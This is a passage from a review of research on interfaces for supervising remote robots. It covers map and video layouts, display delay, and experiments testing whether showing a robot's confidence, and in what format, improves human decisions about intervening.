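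It is unclear how much of the faster reaction came from knowing the cause. A rising score also set off a three-second warning sound, and some participants waited for it to finish before they acted. Every participant used the scores in the same arena and worked without them in another. Six of the 14 thought the arena without scores was harder, and three thought it was easier. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and none of the three significant results would remain significant under the strictest standard correction. The study offers little more than a reason to test properly whether naming the cause helps.

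Some displays don't show what is causing the risk. One design for robot teams by Seo and colleagues combines each robot's health readings into a single cartoon face. An angry red face may catch the supervisor's eye, but it doesn't show whether the robot has a flat battery and needs to come home, or has a weak connection and may only need to move a few metres.

In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) argue that people gain less from abstract confidence values than from knowing where the robot needs attention, confirmation or correction. For example, a display could fade the parts of a planned path that rest on incomplete sensing, or highlight an object that the robot may have misidentified. The position paper does not test this claim, and in two of its three scenarios the person works beside the robot rather than remotely.

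The rule supports part of the argument, because a marked location helps the supervisor choose how to help. But the supervisor must also decide whether to help at all, and a percentage close to the threshold may matter a great deal for that decision. If a screen highlights six doubtful stretches of path without showing which is likely to end in a fall, the supervisor has to check all six.

### Putting the map and the video together

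Operators have to work to locate a problem when the map is in one panel and the video in another. If the camera points left while the robot drives north-east, they have to rotate one view in their head to match the other. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, built a display that does this rotation for them. It lays the map on the floor of a 3-D scene, raises the obstacles from it and puts a model of the robot in its current position. The video appears on a panel in the direction the camera is pointing, and the operator sees the scene from above and behind the robot.

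They compared this joined view with separate panels in a series of experiments, mostly with people driving the robot by hand.

| Task | People | Separate panels | Joined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated | 32 | 249 seconds | 212 seconds |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 553 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Map an unknown room, simulated | 30 per display | 272 seconds | 178 seconds |
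| Check side corridors with a movable camera, simulated | 44 per display | 250 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Search a cave for six minutes, simulated | 18 | 18.1 places identified | 21.1 places identified |

(In the two route-following tests the scene showed obstacles from the robot's current sensor readings, without a stored map. The times for mapping a room cover only those who finished, and 17 of the 30 people with separate panels did not, compared with nine of the 30 with the joined view.)

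Over the set route in simulation, participants also hit obstacles less often with the joined view (30 times) than with separate panels (237 times).

The advantage was much smaller when 18 people searched a real building for hidden objects. They identified each object about 10% faster with the joined view, but the total time and the number of objects found did not differ significantly. Nielsen and colleagues think the joined view helps a search mainly by making navigation easier. They also noticed that many novices had trouble working the camera while driving, which a better view of the map would not fix.

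One of their experiments shows that extra information can slow people down. Twenty-four people drove a simulated robot through mazes with the map, the video or both. With separate panels, they were slower with both than with the map alone, probably because the video drew their attention without helping them find the way. In the joined view, adding the video did not slow them down. In real corridors, the map in its own panel was the worst display, people did much better with video, and the joined view with both map and video gave the best results.

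These results support the joined view as a driving aid, but the people in the tests were already in control, so the experiments don't show whether it would help a supervisor decide better when to take over. The tests also covered only flat floors, where a map of walls and open space contains most of what a driver needs, while the operator on the rocky slope needed to see the shape of the ground.

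### Time left and consequences

The evidence for showing the time left is mostly anecdotal. One drone operator told Senaratne and colleagues about noticing a low-battery warning late because they were looking elsewhere. Another operator was late to guide two robots that were trying to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. Both screens in the experiment by Ruan and colleagues had a countdown to the end of the mission, so the results don't show what effect the countdown had. The time left in a mission is also different from the time until a robot fails.

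A battery reading is more useful to a supervisor when it is given as a deadline. A supervisor who sees "Battery 20%" still has to work out whether the drone can get back, while one who sees "Six minutes of flight left, four minutes to return" knows there are two minutes to decide. A robot that simulates its plan could produce a similar deadline for other dangers by recording when failures happen in the simulated runs.

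The consequences of failure matter most when two robots need help at once. Suppose one robot has a 40% chance of getting stuck for a while, which would lose 10 points, and another has a 15% chance of a fall that would lose 100. If help prevents 80% of failures, it would save an average of 3.2 points for the first robot and 12 for the second. If each intervention also loses 8 points, the supervisor should help only the second robot, even though the first is more likely to fail. A display that ranks robots by chance of failure would wrongly put the first one on top.

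Seven of the 16 interviewees said that severity changes how much attention a robot needs. Drone operators said they deal with critical errors before less serious ones, and others said a robot that is only waiting for instructions can keep waiting. One search-robot operator warned that switching back and forth between two robots in critical places can mean losing both. This operator's solution was to stop one robot, or give it something safer to do, while helping the other. To gain time this way, a supervisor has to know which robot can safely stop.

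### What the robot will do if nobody helps

The rule uses the chance of failure if nobody steps in, which depends on what the robot does next by itself. A robot that is stuck can look identical to one that has stopped to work out a new route. In the interview study, an aircraft-parts worker thought a robot had broken when it was planning, and disrupted the job by doing things it was not set up to handle. A drone operator made the opposite mistake, assuming that the drone's fail-safes would always deal with a low battery, and was late to bring it back to a safe landing spot.

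*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge when to intervene. The researchers recruited 27 staff and PhD students at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, and classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. Each person watched the same four recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. The screen showed a 3-D map with the robot's planned route, camera images, a list of tasks and status messages, but no risk estimate.

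The researchers built a failure into each recording. The robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end or near an obstacle after a slope. In the third recording, it instead chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. Participants could step in once per recording by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with that waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel it covered.

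Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to visible signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The experienced operators waited until closer to failure, and their comments suggest they were giving the robot time to recover on its own. One said of the second recording that the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task if they had been more patient.

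The robot covered significantly more ground than it did alone after intermediate and experienced participants stepped in, but not after novices did, and some of the novices' waypoints left it worse off. In the third recording, the robot did better alone than with human help. It was not in serious difficulty for most of that run, and only a few participants spotted the wrong turn near the end. The map showed the planned route throughout, so displaying the information was not enough to make most participants notice the error. A mark on the unexplored tunnel, of the kind Grubert and colleagues propose, might have helped.

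These results call for some caution. The study had only five experienced operators, and the statistical tests treat each person's four runs as runs by four different people, which overstates the certainty. Real supervisors can also replace a bad waypoint with a better one. Everyone used the same screen, so the study cannot show whether a different one would have helped the novices.

The experienced operators seem to have known how often this robot gets itself out of trouble, which the screen did not show. A message such as "blocked, trying another route, will ask for help in 20 seconds" would give a novice some of that knowledge. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and novices were especially keen on this.

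The study also shows that the rule needs an allowance for help that does harm. If one intervention in 20 ruins a run that would have gone well, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 10% to about 15%. For a novice who is likely to make things worse, it is higher still. Novices may not realise this, because they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate group. (Only 19 of the 27 gave a rating.)

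### What the supervisor can do about it

Jiang and colleagues found that novices and experienced operators differed partly in how they set waypoints. Nearly everyone placed them close to the robot, but experienced operators turned them so that the robot would head away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often got the direction wrong, and in the first recording they sent the robot into the narrow tunnel. They had seen that something was wrong and could act, but did not foresee what their action would do.

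Experienced people make this mistake too. A drone operator in the interview study chose the wrong one of two kinds of waypoint, and the drone flew backwards. The operator understood why only after finishing the run and looking at the scan. Three of the drone operators were also unsure what some of the errors, warnings and controls on their screens meant. Four interviewees wanted to compare their own prediction with the robot's before they sent a command, for instance by watching a simulation of the command. Such a preview would help a supervisor estimate *e* for each action before incurring *c*. Separate experiments address whether the robot should also recommend an action or give its reasons.

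### How old the information is

Every figure on the screen is at least slightly out of date. If the latest picture is eight seconds old, a walking robot may already have passed the gap the supervisor is studying.

Even short delays slow people down. Nielsen and colleagues had 18 volunteers drive through simulated mazes with delays of zero, half a second and one second. People were 27%, 26% and 19% faster, respectively, with the joined view than with separate panels. With the joined view, they took about as long as people using separate panels with half a second less delay. The reduction in collisions shrank faster, from 84% with no delay to 27% at one second. A better layout can make up for some delay, but it helps less as the delay grows.

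A display can also correct for the delay. In their route-following experiment, Nielsen and colleagues measured the delay and moved the on-screen robot model as soon as the operator gave a command, before the real robot reported back. They did not test this correction separately from the rest of the display.

Another approach is to always show the newest data. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's operator station at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the organisers deliberately degraded the radio link. Small pictures arrived quickly over one channel and better ones arrived late, in bursts, over another. The screen always showed whichever picture had arrived last. The team solved seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes, but it had two main operators and seven assistants, and nobody ran the tasks without this feature for comparison. An operator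 could also mistake a frozen view of an empty corridor for a live one unless the screen shows when the camera took the picture.

Supervisors' memories also go out of date. One search-robot operator told Senaratne and colleagues about sending a robot back to a door it had opened earlier, only to find the door closed. The operator had assumed that nothing in the building would move, and had relied on memory instead of checking the laser data. A mark on the map where something had changed since the operator last looked might have helped, though a time stamp probably would not have.

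## Does showing the robot's confidence improve decisions?

Showing people how confident a robot is improved their decisions in some experiments and made no overall difference in others. In one experiment that found no improvement, the confidence reports were accurate and people clearly used them, so bad estimates and inattention can't explain all of the null results. Success seems to depend on whether the report contained something people could not find out for themselves and whether they had another option.

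### Crossing ground that only the robot knows

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to help a simulated robot cross a grid about 30 squares long and seven wide. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot into a random neighbouring square, but only when the robot was driving itself. The map showed only the goal and the squares the robot's sensors had reached. People could switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort the task.

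The robot had planned its route for the whole layout and simulated the crossing 100 times before it set off. In half the tasks, it then reported its confidence in a short sentence above the map, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". An informed report therefore reflected craters the person could not yet see.

Each task was worth 5 points towards a cash bonus. Participants lost all 5 if the robot ended up in a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Aborting was better than leaving the robot to drive if its chance of success was below 40%. Driving 30 squares by hand lost as many points as aborting, but taking over for a few squares around some debris lost very few. A person who knew that a crossing was risky therefore had good reason to take over or abort.

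People had significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with no report. They also aborted more often, so they probably avoided some failures by giving up the task rather than by crossing more successfully. Conlon and colleagues compared outcomes instead of points, so it is unclear whether the extra aborts were worthwhile. They report an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, but their printed test result gives about 0.15. The test also treats each person's eight or so tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

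The reports also changed who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion, the robot's moves minus the person's moves, divided by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, it is 20/40, or 0.5. The control proportion was significantly lower when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence than when it reported good or very good confidence, so people took over more on the harder crossings. They still left some driving to the robot even when it reported very bad confidence.

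Informed reports hardly changed how much people trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability were slightly higher with informed reports, but neither difference was significant. People trusted a robot that drove well far more than one that made half its moves at random. A good report should lower trust before a hard crossing and raise it before an easy one, which may leave the average unchanged, so the similar trust ratings don't count against the reports. People also took over at better times when they had informed reports, which matters more than the trust ratings.

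One detail of the design probably weakened the reports. As Conlon and colleagues describe it, the robot always simulated its normal driving, even for participants whose robot then made half its moves at random. Those participants got "informed" reports based on better driving than their robot's.

Israelsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same framework, in which 255 online supervisors had a simpler choice. They looked at maps for the delivery truck that had to escape a motorcycle gang, and either authorised or cancelled each run. They earned money for successful runs, lost a lot if the truck was captured, and lost a little if they cancelled. Some supervisors saw the truck's outcome assessment, some saw its rating of its own planning software, some saw both, and some saw neither.

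The supervisors who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and they trusted the truck slightly more. Unlike the people in the grid experiment, they could see the road map and the starting points. But it is hard to judge from a map how often a truck will get through, and the truck had simulated the chase many times. A report can be useful when people can see the facts but can't work out in time what they imply.

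It makes sense that two reports did better than one. If the truck is predicted to be caught, the map may have no good route, or the planner may have stopped before finding one. Israelsen and colleagues point out that an outcome score is trustworthy only when the plan behind it is good.

### When low confidence means the advice is probably wrong

The evidence from professionals comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on how to handle it. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its current confidence throughout.

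The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged more accurately how often the aid was right. Price (2012) reviews the experiment in the dissertation *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* and adds that the pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, 70%, made about twice as many errors. They followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

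The drawback was that some pilots always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore crude but sensible for a pilot who had no other way to check it.

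A rough calculation shows how much reporting confidence can help. Suppose the aid gives advice 100 times, 70 times with high confidence and 30 times with low, and the pilot can only follow the advice or take the one alternative. (The real display also had a middle level.) A pilot who always follows the advice is right about 70 times, while one who follows only the high-confidence advice is right about 85 times, despite rejecting seven or eight pieces of good advice.

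The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not require extra attention, but Price objects that a task everyone fails can't be used to compare how distracting the displays are. The experiment leaves open whether a confidence display would distract a remote supervisor from a second task, which matters a good deal in that job.

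### Accurate labels and no overall benefit

The clearest null result comes from an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and detectability, allowing for route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Its wrong recommendations left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

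For 67 of the students, the adviser also said whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned beforehand that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and these figures were exact. In every 100 missions, the adviser was right in 45 of the 50 where it was highly confident and 30 of the 50 where it was somewhat confident.

The labels had no significant overall effect on anything that Tatasciore and colleagues measured, including accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The display of the adviser's reasoning, which they tested in the same experiment, did have effects. The averages below come from the two versions of that display.

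| | Without confidence labels | With confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, basic display | 85% | 87% |
| Hit rate, display with reasoning | 91% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate, basic display | 72% | 72% |
| Correct rejection rate, display with reasoning | 73% | 73% |

The students had not ignored the labels, though. Their behaviour changed from one mission to the next:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
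|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |

When the adviser was only somewhat confident, the students caught more of its errors but also turned down more of its good advice. The labels changed how willing students were to agree, but their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) did not differ significantly.

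### How much was there to gain?

One reason is that better use of the labels could not have raised the students' scores by much. During 20 practice missions without the adviser, they chose correctly about 83% of the time, so they were already better at the task than the adviser. A student who accepted all the highly confident advice and worked out the other missions alone would be right 90% of the time on half the missions and 83% on the other half, or 86.5% overall.

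| Way of deciding | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 75% |
| Ignore the adviser | 83% |
| Students without labels, observed | about 84% |
| Students with labels, observed | about 85% |
| Accept when "highly confident", otherwise decide alone | 86.5% |

This is only an illustration. The 83% comes from the students' first attempts, and they may have improved with practice. Students can also combine the advice with their own checks rather than rely on only one. But in this illustration, even sensible use of perfectly accurate labels would have improved on the students' actual results by only a point or two.

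The pilots' habit of rejecting all low-confidence advice would have done harm here. A student who did this would get 45 of the high-confidence missions right and 20 of the others, for a total of 65%, which is worse than accepting everything. The right response to "low confidence" depends on the number behind it. If the advice has a 25% chance of being right, it is worse than a coin toss and the person should favor the opposite choice. At 60%, it is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone with no time to check should accept it.

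The confidence labels could have helped the students more by saving time than by preventing errors. When the adviser was highly confident, the students spent about ten seconds on each mission and chose correctly in 88% of them. They would have been correct in 90% if they had accepted every recommendation immediately. By checking, they accepted only about two of the five wrong recommendations in every 100 missions, but they also rejected about four good ones.

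These students had no other task, so they had no use for spare seconds. A supervisor looking after several robots could use that time elsewhere. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where graded alarms did help, participants were also doing a second task, so they had less time to check and probably relied more on the grades. Price's account of the pilots also suggests that workload matters, because over-reliance without the confidence display was worst when workload was high.

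### Why the labels moved bias

The students' change in bias was mostly the right response to the labels, because people should agree more readily when advice with a given label is right more often. But even a perfectly calibrated label doesn't show which pieces of advice with that label are wrong, so there is little reason for sensitivity to improve.

Signal detection theory gives the bias that produces the most correct decisions. If *P* is the share of advice that is right, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best value is:

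*c* = ln[(1 − *P*)/*P*] / d′

For the "somewhat confident" advice, *P* is 0.6 and the best bias is −0.22. The students averaged −0.23, which is almost ideal. For the "highly confident" advice, *P* is 0.9 and the best bias is −1.22, but the students averaged only −0.53, so they were too wary of it. Even with the ideal bias for both labels, they would have scored only about 87% or 88% overall.

Whether the students' wariness was a mistake depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. With a bias of −1.22, they would have accepted about 60% of the wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident". That is fine in an experiment where a wrong choice loses one point. If the advice is to send a robot across a gap, and a fall would end the mission, a supervisor may prefer to keep checking.

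The labels in this experiment were also unrelated to the missions. Tatasciore and colleagues fixed how many right and wrong recommendations should carry each label, then assigned the labels at random within those limits. In a tunnel, a robot's confidence usually drops for a reason, such as dust on a sensor or ground it has never crossed. If it drops just as the picture goes grey, the supervisor has a hint about what to check. The students had no such hint, so these results may understate how much a real robot's confidence could help. They may also overstate it, because no real robot's labels will match its accuracy so exactly.

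### Reports that contain no information

People can also act on meaningless confidence reports. In the grid experiment by Conlon and colleagues, some participants had a robot that reported a random confidence level. With only about four reports each, they had little chance of finding this out. They tended to follow the reports anyway, driving more by hand when the robot reported low confidence than when it reported high confidence.

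The favourable result is harder to interpret because Conlon and colleagues tested informed reports against no reports, but did not test whether informed reports led to fewer failures than random ones. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing any report, if it reminded people that the crossing was dangerous and that they could abort. Comparing informed reports with random ones directly would show how much of the benefit came from the information behind the reports.

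The null result in Wolff's (2022) master's thesis, *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, is less surprising because the robot's confidence reports were random. In a search-and-rescue game with 66 volunteers, a robot secretly played by an experimenter recommended first aid, a medical team, evacuation or no action for each victim. The volunteers knew that it was right 70% of the time. In one of two missions, the robot also gave its confidence in each recommendation. These figures averaged 70%, but Wolff randomised them across victims, so a high figure did not mean that the recommendation was more likely to be right.

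The thesis's abstract reports higher trust with confidence information, but the difference was not significant. Volunteers accepted about 70% of the recommendations with or without it. Wolff considers this reliance well judged because it matches the robot's accuracy, but a person could accept 70% of the recommendations and still accept the wrong ones. Wolff acknowledges that the sample was too small and that knowing the robot was 70% accurate may have guided people more than the confidence reports did. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether informative reports work.

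How well a robot assesses itself can matter even when its skill stays the same. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), people worked with two image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Both were right 80% of the time. One based its confidence on the probability it gave its answer, which is a poor guide to errors. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the answer was correct. Each classifier requested help based on its confidence, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to give it.

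Teams performed about 5% better with the classifier that had the trained network, and people trusted it about 40% more. They also over-relied and under-relied on it less often. However, each of the two rounds had only eight participants, whom Warmsley and colleagues recruited at their own company. People saw the confidence score only after they had decided, so the experiment tests well-timed requests for help more than a confidence display.

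The task also suited this kind of help unusually well. The pictures were clear photographs of things almost anyone can name, such as cats and ships. The classifier's answer stayed hidden until the person had decided whether to step in, and the team scored nothing if the person stepped in when the answer was right. To score well, people had to know whether the hidden answer was wrong, and the request for help was their main clue.

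### Hidden facts and another course of action

Set side by side, the experiments show a pattern:

| Experiment | What the report added | What else people could do | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid robot, Conlon and colleagues | The danger of ground outside sensor range | Drive by hand or abort | Fewer failures, more aborts |
| Delivery truck, Israelsen and colleagues | Odds that are hard to judge from a map | Cancel the run | More deliveries with both reports |
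| Icing advice, McGuirl and Sarter | How reliable the aid was at that moment | Reject the advice or change course | Fewer stalls |
| Image labels, Warmsley and colleagues | Whether a hidden answer was likely to be wrong | Name the object themselves | About 5% better |
| Vehicle choice, Tatasciore and colleagues | How often such advice was right, with all the mission data already on screen | Choose the other vehicle | No overall change |
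| Rescue game, Wolff | Nothing, because the figures were random | Send different help | No significant change in reliance |

The students choosing vehicles could take another option on every mission without penalty, but they didn't need the report because they could work out the right answer from the screen and usually did. The volunteers in the rescue game were in a similar position. The robot's bad recommendations came from hazards such as fire or dust that it had not accounted for, and the volunteers' job was to spot them. A machine's confidence is least useful when a person can see errors that the machine can't detect.

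Other experiments fit the same account. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. People could see the same dots that the aid analysed, and its stated certainty did not improve how they used its advice. Price describes a 2009 target-detection experiment by Spain and Bliss in which people made good use of the aid's confidence when the picture was degraded. They followed the aid's advice when its confidence was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low.

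In Price's own experiment, people chose a prescription drug plan with the help of an automated adviser, and could agree with its suggestion, disagree or "peek" first. Here too, those who saw the adviser's confidence did no better than those who saw none, whatever the format. Price doubts whether people used the confidence information at all. One possible reason is that comparing plans already took up most of their attention.

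This explanation was devised after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways. The pilots were professionals who knew what a stall means, while most of the other participants were students or people working online for small payments. No experiment kept the report and task the same and varied only what people could see or only what they could do. A direct test could run the grid task with the whole map lit up and check whether the reports still prevented failures.

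Showing the robot's confidence can improve decisions only if the supervisor has a better action to take, and the experiments made sure that one existed. In the grid task, debris could not knock the robot off course while a person was driving, so taking over removed part of the danger. Taking over a real robot through a delayed video link may add danger. An operator interviewed by Robinson and colleagues recalled an earlier run in a cave when the team did not trust the robots' autonomy and their interventions did more harm than good. Some of the novices' waypoints in the study by Jiang and colleagues also did harm.

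In such cases, an accurate report of low confidence could still make the outcome worse. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of getting over the debris by itself, and a novice driving it by hand has a 50% chance. If the novice sees "70%", worries and takes over, the chance of failure rises from 30% to 50%. The novice would have needed both figures to see that leaving the robot alone was the better choice.

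The better action can also become unavailable if the report arrives too late. In the grid and delivery experiments, people saw the report before the robot set off, when they could still choose any option. The benefits found in those experiments may not apply when the report arrives with the robot already halfway along its route.

Some researchers now show other evidence alongside the robot's estimate. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asks people whether they would let a robot arm do a job in their home, such as pouring corn into a pan. In its example, the robot estimates that it would succeed eight times out of ten. Participants also learn that it poured milk successfully in three of five attempts, and that it failed because it knocked over the carton and couldn't pick it up.

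People can use the track record to question the estimate, although five attempts are very few. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed three or fewer times out of five in about a quarter of such tests. The description of the failure may be more useful than either number. Someone who knows that the robot knocks things over can clear the counter or put something under the pan before letting it try.

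## In what form should risk be shown: number, word, colour or picture?

In most experiments that directly compare ways of showing risk, people decide about equally well with any of them as long as they have time to think. The choice seems to matter more when people are in a hurry, or when the form used leaves out information the decision depends on.

### One estimate in six forms

Suppose the robot at the debris heap estimates a 20% chance of getting stuck, which here means failing to cross within three minutes.

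| Form | On the screen | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "20% chance of getting stuck" | The exact figure | How firm the figure is |
| Frequency | "2 in 10 crossings like this get stuck" | The exact figure, as a count of attempts | How firm the figure is |
| Word | "Unlikely to get stuck" | The rough size of the risk | The figure, and any agreed meaning |
| Traffic light | Amber | The band that the risk falls in | The position within the band |
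| Interval | "Between 3% and 56%" | How firm the figure is | The best single estimate, unless the screen adds it |
| Dot plot | 20 dots on a time scale, four of them past three minutes | The chance of every crossing time | Screen space, and seconds spent counting |

None of these forms includes the consequences of getting stuck.

Describing risk in words causes problems because people attach different numbers to the same word. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which phrases such as "likely" matched numerical probabilities only imperfectly. If helping the robot is worthwhile only when the risk is above 10%, a supervisor who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% will step in, but one who takes it to mean 5% will not. Frequencies, such as "1 in 10", avoid this problem, and some researchers have long recommended them because many people find probabilities hard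 to interpret. But the evidence that they work better than percentages is inconclusive, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026).

The interval in the table is a 95% confidence interval for a robot that got stuck in two of ten simulated crossings. If it had got stuck in 200 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 18% to 23%. A supervisor who has to decide immediately can do little with the interval, but one with a minute to spare might let the robot run more simulations first. The interval does not account for errors in the robot's map.

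The dot plot is a quantile dot plot, which *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced for bus predictions on small phone screens. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so with 20 dots, as in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), each is worth 5%. The percentage applies only to the three-minute limit, but if the supervisor learns that the robot has only two minutes to get across, they can count the dots past two minutes instead. Seven dots would mean a 35% chance of being too late.

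### Summaries of a robot's chances

The most direct comparison on robot missions is O'Brien and Arkin's *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*. Their 41 participants, whose average age was 24, decided whether to send a robot on a dangerous mission or leave the job to a human team. Software had calculated the robot's chances of finishing in time and of ending up close enough to its goal. Everyone could look at graphs showing how the chance of success rose as each requirement was loosened.

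Three of the four groups also had a summary that combined the requirements into one overall chance. One group saw a percentage and another saw a bar. The third group saw a thumbs up for success, a thumbs down for failure or a question mark for anything uncertain. In three of the five missions, the robot was certain to succeed or fail, so those missions had a clear right answer.

| Display | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
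|---|---|---|
| Graphs and percentage | 28 | 2 |
| Graphs and bar | 33 | 0 |
| Graphs and symbol | 32 | 1 |
| Graphs only | 22 | 5 |

People with a summary were right 97% of the time, compared with 81% for people with only the graphs. The difference among the four groups was significant. But each person made three of these decisions, so the five errors made without a summary may have come from two or three people. O'Brien and Arkin suspect that these people misread the graphs or combined the two requirements wrongly.

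The summaries did not save time overall. People read the summary and then usually looked at the graphs too, and the group with only the graphs was the quickest on average, though the difference was not significant. The percentage was the only summary that significantly reduced the time people spent on the graphs, from 57 seconds to 32.

The three kinds of summary led to similar decisions, but the test was unlikely to show a difference. When the chance of success is 0% or 100%, a thumb symbol is as informative as a number, and all three groups made almost no mistakes. The other two missions had a 70% and a 30% chance of success. The symbol for both was the same question mark, but people could get the missing detail from the graphs. Across the three summary groups, 22 of 32 people sent the robot at 70% and 16 of 32 at 30%. O'Brien and Arkin did not score these choices because neither mission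 had a clear right answer.

They recommend making the full results the main display, with the summary alongside as a check. That suits someone planning a mission at a desk, but a supervisor whose robot will reach an edge in 40 seconds doesn't have time to spend 32 seconds on graphs.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested more forms on a simpler task, the blue and orange dot images described earlier. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer and the strength of its evidence. Across three experiments, the aid showed this strength as a raw value, a confidence rating, a verbal description, a verbal description with a spatial display, or a likelihood ratio, which is how many times better the evidence fits one answer than the other. People performed about equally well with every form, but well below what they could have achieved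 by optimally combining the aid's judgement with their own.

In the related thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) reports that people also did about as well when the aid gave only an answer, without indicating its strength. The results are good evidence that a new format will not correct people's poor use of advice. But people could see the dots for themselves, so the results don't show which format is best for a robot that has information its supervisor lacks.

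### A picture compared with a hesitating robot

A robot can also express doubt by slowing down. *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a picture. In the study, 36 people recruited through a university notice board packed boxes of pills beside a robot arm after an imaginary factory mishap. For half of them, a phone on the arm showed 100 small pill boxes, with a share lit up to match the robot's confidence that the pills were sound. For the other half, the arm hovered over each box for up to six seconds, then carried it more slowly the less confident the robot was. Participants then shipped the package or set it aside for testing.

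Schömbs and colleagues chose these displays after 60 online raters watched videos of six options and judged whether the robot's confidence was low, high or 100%. The raters were right 79% of the time with the array of pill boxes, 77% with a bar, 71% with a gauge and 67% with the slowed movement. At 98% confidence, 80% were right with the array, but only 30% with the gauge and 20% with the bar, probably because a bar that is 98% full looks completely full.

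In the main experiment, each person packed ten packages with a robot that was mostly unsure (15–25% confident), ten with one mostly confident (90–99%) and ten with one always 100% confident. People who watched the arm's movement shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of ten, while people who saw the picture shipped 4.7. When the robot was always 100% confident, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with seven of 18 in the picture group. Six people in the picture group changed their minds about a package during this batch, but nobody in the movement group did. Several people who saw the picture said that the 100% confident robot seemed overconfident.

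It is hard to tell which group decided better. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only at 100% confidence, so the movement group's extra shipments were right when the robot was fully confident and wrong otherwise. Most people in the picture group set themselves a confidence threshold, often between 90% and 95%. People in the movement group tended to describe the robot as simply confident or not, which is understandable because the arm took only 1.1 seconds longer at 90% confidence than at 100%.

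A remote supervisor who sees one video frame a second, like Team MARBLE's, would probably miss a difference that small, and could think a longer pause meant the robot was planning or the video had frozen. Showing the risk as a picture on the screen avoids this confusion.

After each batch, the questionnaire asked people to estimate the robot's "average uncertainty", although the displays had shown its confidence. For the robot that was always 100% confident, the picture group's answers averaged 76% and varied widely. Some people may have answered 0%, which is correct for uncertainty. A supervisor could confuse the two measures in the same way if one panel shows the risk of failure and another shows the chance of success.

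### Dot plots and bus passengers

The best results for any picture come from an online experiment on catching a bus, reported in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 408 participants, who each used one of ten displays. In each of 40 rounds, participants saw a prediction of when an imaginary bus would come and chose when to be at the stop. They earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they reached their destination late. After each round, they saw what had happened.

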